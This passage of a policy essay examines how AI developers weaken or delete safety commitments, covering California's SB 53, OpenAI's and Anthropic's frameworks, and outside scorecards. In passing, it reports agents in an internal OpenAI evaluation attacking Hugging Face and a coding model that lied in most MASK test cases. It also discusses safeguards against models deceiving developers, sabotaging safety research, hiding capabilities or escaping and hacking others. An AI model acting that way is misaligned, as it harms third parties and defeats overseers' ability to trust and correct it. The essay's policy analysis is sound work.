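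The public also can't easily tell whether OpenAI is complying. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that opposed the restructuring, cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. OpenAI had not described this good conduct in any detail. However, the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It wants OpenAI to use the annual public report that the memorandum requires to explain the delays, and to confirm that it still stands by its pledge to stop competing.

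The difference between specific and vague wording matters most in consumer protection law. Courts treat some advertising as puffery, praise so general that no reasonable customer would rely on it. "We care deeply about safety" is probably puffery, while "outside experts test every model before release" is a factual claim that someone can prove false. But breaking a specific promise doesn't by itself make the promise deceptive. The person suing may have to show that the company never intended to keep it, or that the promise misdescribed what the company was doing at the time.

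State officials have already used OpenAI's own words against it. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states complained to OpenAI that it had called its testing environment "secure and isolated" but had not confirmed that it was. They believe OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, responds "Not so" to OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

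Florida's complaint also quotes the mission statement on OpenAI's website, PPC Land reports. That version omits "safely", so the edit to the tax form didn't keep the mission out of court. Florida accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks while it marketed ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2026). A developer could face that accusation even if it had never promised safety, so deleting its claims can offer only limited protection.

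Investors have had more legal power over Anthropic since it published a prospectus and sold shares to the public. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Congress gave companies' forecasts special protection, but it doesn't cover first public offerings, although courts may still excuse a forecast that came with clear warnings. This legal risk is one reason Anthropic's lawyers attached a disclaimer to its stated purpose. OpenAI appears to have published no prospectus, but Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to sell shares in 2027 or sooner.

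In an injury lawsuit, a company's safety statement usually serves as evidence. It doesn't automatically set the legal standard of care, but a lawyer can use it to show that the company knew about a danger or considered a precaution practical. Suppose a developer promised to alert parents when a teenager talks about suicide, then removed the promise. A family suing over a later death could no longer say that the company broke its word, but they could still use the old page to show that the company had thought such alerts were possible.

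### What California's law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from using models internally.

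The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define the term. A company could therefore decide that deleting a sentence about outside testers was immaterial and give no reason.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, how the developer manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, in circumstances such as a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The ban also covers statements made outside the framework, so an executive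 could break it in an interview. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A developer has to publish the framework, so it can't comply by saying nothing. With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. This is very different from Canada's law on environmental claims, which penalised unsupported statements but didn't require companies to make any. Oil producers then emptied their website.

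That last requirement would help readers tell whether the hypothetical developer had stopped outside testing or only deleted its sentence about it, because its later reports would show whether outsiders still assessed each model. Readers might still miss a cut in testing time, because the law requires only a summary. Developers can also redact details to protect trade secrets and security.

Developers can still legally stay silent on other matters. If a model escapes and hacks another company without injuring anyone, the developer has to report it only if the damage is catastrophic or the model deceived the developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, but the law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

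### Why the law may favour looser promises

SB 53 makes it difficult for developers to stay silent, but it also gives them a reason to write promises they can't break. Its good-faith exception covers false statements but not a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. If a developer sincerely promises to have outsiders test every model and runs out of time before one release, it has broken the law. It would not have done so if it had promised only that it "may" consult outsiders.

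The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes for the Midas Project that Anthropic was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in revenue. At that rate, it took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The fine alone therefore gives a developer little reason to weaken its framework. A developer might worry more about an official finding that it had broken its own safety policy, because customers and investors would learn of the finding and other plaintiffs could quote it.

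The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further than SB 53. Developers can sign it to show they are meeting their duties under the EU AI Act. Zhu reports that signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, explain how and why the framework changed in a changelog attached to each update, and send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The public may see less than the AI Office does. OpenAI, for example, describes its published document as a summary of the framework it maintains for the EU.

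New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher. She argues that current laws do not stop developers from weakening their commitments. A company can loosen a rule, explain the change by the deadline and then comply with the looser rule. Zhu found that unannounced changes were no less common after SB 53 took effect (67%, against 60% before), though that comparison is based on only eight revisions.

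### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

The first public dispute over SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

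OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

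Gallagher adds that OpenAI mentions "activating associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report, but acknowledges on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. The outside writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the framework wasn't ambiguous, as did Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. These objections are serious, but nobody with the power to decide the matter has publicly done so.

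Nolan mentions no formal filing, and the Midas Project couldn't have sued under SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation is plausible but unproven. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". OpenAI was open to the accusation because its framework tied a particular safeguard to a particular risk level, and it defended itself by pointing to imprecise wording in the same text. A lawyer drafting the next framework could conclude that specific commitments invite accusations and imprecise wording helps answer them.

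### One document for the law and another for ambitions

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI identifies it as its framework under SB 53 and designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". The older Preparedness Framework continues, and OpenAI (2026) said that framework would cover practices that go beyond the law.

The new framework is looser in some important places. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous level, while the new framework has no such rule. The new framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation.

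The coalition also contrasts the older framework's provisions on outside testing with a line in the new one that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That difference is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework had already left outside testing largely to OpenAI's discretion. The new framework does commit OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, although the company decides what is acceptable, and to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update.

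Anthropic had earlier separated its legal compliance document from its voluntary safety policy. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic said the bill would make developers "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks" and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of existing practice. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. The company still calls the Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary framework". Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, and says it sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

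Having two documents has an innocent explanation. Anthropic writes that it wants the policy to focus on its most important measures and will deal with different legal requirements separately. It also says that much of the compliance framework grew out of practices it has followed for years. Without the separation, lawyers might have insisted on cutting the more ambitious policy down to what the company was sure to achieve. Readers still have the ambitious text, but in practice they have lost some of the state's help in enforcing it.

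A court might have to decide how much outsiders have lost. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever their title, so the attorney general could argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts as one of OpenAI's frameworks under the law, particularly since OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". Either way, the ban on misleading statements applies to both, so OpenAI couldn't falsely claim to be following the voluntary one.

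### Staff, journalists and scorecards

When a developer deletes a safety commitment, its employees lose legal protection as well as an argument. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law, which includes breaking its own framework. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports with directors every quarter. If a framework promises outside tests before each release and an engineer learns that her company skipped them, she has a clear violation to report. If the company had already deleted the promise, she would need reasonable cause to believe that its conduct posed a specific and substantial danger to the public, unless it had broken another part of the law or she could rely on California's broader whistleblower rules.

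Journalists use companies' commitments to ask better questions. Four days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin asking whether the models had reached the "critical" level in the company's framework and what safeguards OpenAI planned before continuing. Without a published level, Calvin could still have called the models dangerous, but he couldn't have held OpenAI to its own definition.

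In February 2026, Google released an improved version of Gemini 3 Deep Think. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, Google first said that the existing evaluations applied, then that it had run additional tests, according to Gallagher. The promise led to this disclosure even though it didn't specify how large an increase would count.

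Outsiders can catch a violation more easily when the limit is a number. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of models that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Outsiders can't make that comparison under xAI's current criteria.

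Outsiders can use scorecards to compare companies systematically against their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight pledges that developers made to the Biden administration. They divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the pledges. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%.

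The researchers gave a company zero whether it had failed to act or had published nothing. That is fair as a measure of public accountability, but it can't identify greenhushing. Companies averaged just 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may have had poor security, while others may have kept quiet about good security to avoid helping thieves. The companies had never promised to publish evidence, except in the pledge on public reporting. The scorecard also depends on specific wording, because researchers would struggle to turn "we value safety" into an indicator.

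### Are promises that nobody can enforce worth having?

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen defend companies that describe ideals they haven't yet reached. They argue that such talk can help bring about the conduct it describes, because people inside and outside the company begin to expect that conduct. If critics treat every gap between words and practice as hypocrisy, companies may talk only about what they have already done and lose a reason to improve.

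This is a reason to keep statements of aims, but not false statements of fact. Saying "We are working towards outside testing of every model" can create pressure to do the testing. Falsely saying "Outside experts test every model" reduces that pressure, because readers think the problem is already solved. A developer that deletes the false claim helps its readers, but it would help them more by replacing the claim with the statement of its aim.

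Sceptics think companies drop unenforceable promises as soon as they become hard to keep. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Wang and colleagues warn that a voluntary pledge can give the impression of significant action when a company has changed nothing. On this view, outsiders lose only a false impression when a developer removes its pledge.

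Anthropic's experience partly supports each side. Its voluntary policy led it to adopt precautionary safeguards in 2025 that no regulator required, but it later dropped its promise to pause. Outsiders got moderately expensive precautions but could not count on a pause, which would have been very expensive. The safeguards are worth having, and a company that had promised nothing might not have adopted them.

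Strict promises also have a drawback that the sceptics overlook. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since a finding that a model was dangerous could have forced the company to slow down. According to Gallagher, he didn't think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Still, a rule that penalises a company so heavily for finding danger can bias the tests meant to detect it. Outsiders may therefore get more honest results from a softer promise, if they can see the tests.

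### Punishing false claims without rewarding silence

Zhu's proposal would take less work than the other available remedies. A developer would list each material change to a commitment, say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker, and let readers check the list against the text. Microsoft's entry about "adjusting the update cadence", for example, would become "reviews at least every twelve months instead of every six; weaker". A redline, with every edit marked, would also satisfy the duty to disclose changes, but developers could hide a deleted safeguard among hundreds of punctuation changes. A list that labels each change as stronger or weaker is therefore better.

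The list is useful only if the old text stays available. Anthropic withdrew three versions of its compliance framework, which are no longer available. Regulators could require developers to keep every version online. The EU's AI Office may not need a new law to start comparing versions itself, because signatories already send it each update.

Outsiders can also monitor deletions without waiting for regulators. The Midas Project's Watchtower logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. A project like this can cover home pages, principles and mission statements as well as frameworks. It catches only changes in wording, so someone must still find out whether practice changed. A small nonprofit may also miss pages or run out of money, so universities or libraries would be sensible places for a second archive.

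Protecting developers that act in good faith could make specific promises less risky. Legislators could extend SB 53's good-faith exception to a developer that misses one of its own targets, as long as it made a reasonable effort and disclosed the failure promptly. For example, a company whose outside testers fell ill would avoid a penalty if it disclosed the missed testing before release, but not if it concealed the problem. This fits psychological evidence that people forgive hypocrites who openly admit the specific lapse. Companies might treat the exception as permission to miss targets, so it should not cover repeated failures.

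The earlier invented figures show how this might work. A specific pledge beat a vague claim only if the yearly chance of an accident was below 3.3%, mainly because the pledge carried an expected legal cost of 100 after an accident. If good-faith protection halved that cost, the threshold would rise to 5.7%. If instead scorecards gave vague claims no credit, and this cut their yearly benefit from 6 to 2, the threshold would rise to 6.7% without any change in the law. With both changes, the specific pledge would be the best choice up to a risk of 11.1%. Above that, the developer would say nothing, unless a score of zero also drove away customers.

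Scorecards therefore have to penalize silence too, but scoring it as failure works best for information that a developer can safely publish. For model weights, a scorecard could accept confirmation from an independent auditor in place of technical details. It could also list "no evidence" separately from "evidence of failure" and give credit for neither, so that readers could tell which companies had only been quiet. Wang and colleagues suggest that future pledges include a date, such as six months after signing, by which each company reports what it has done.

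None of these remedies stops a developer from writing an easy standard and meeting it. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, because it designed the framework to be easy to pass. She compares this with financial reporting, where an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules. She also cites Dean Ball's counterargument that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A board of technical specialists could meet part of that objection, but it would have to revise its rules often and announce when it weakens them.

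A common standard would also remove the excuse that rivals have promised less, but it would cost money. In August 2026, OpenAI proposed wider safety requirements for California. Fortune (2026) quoted the company's complaint that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told the magazine that OpenAI's competitors might be less able to absorb such costs.

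Federal politicians could strengthen or override these laws. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a national framework based on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The White House had recommended in March that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher reports that it proposed no federal duty to publish a safety framework in their place. If Congress followed the White House's plan, developers could again say as little about safety as they liked.
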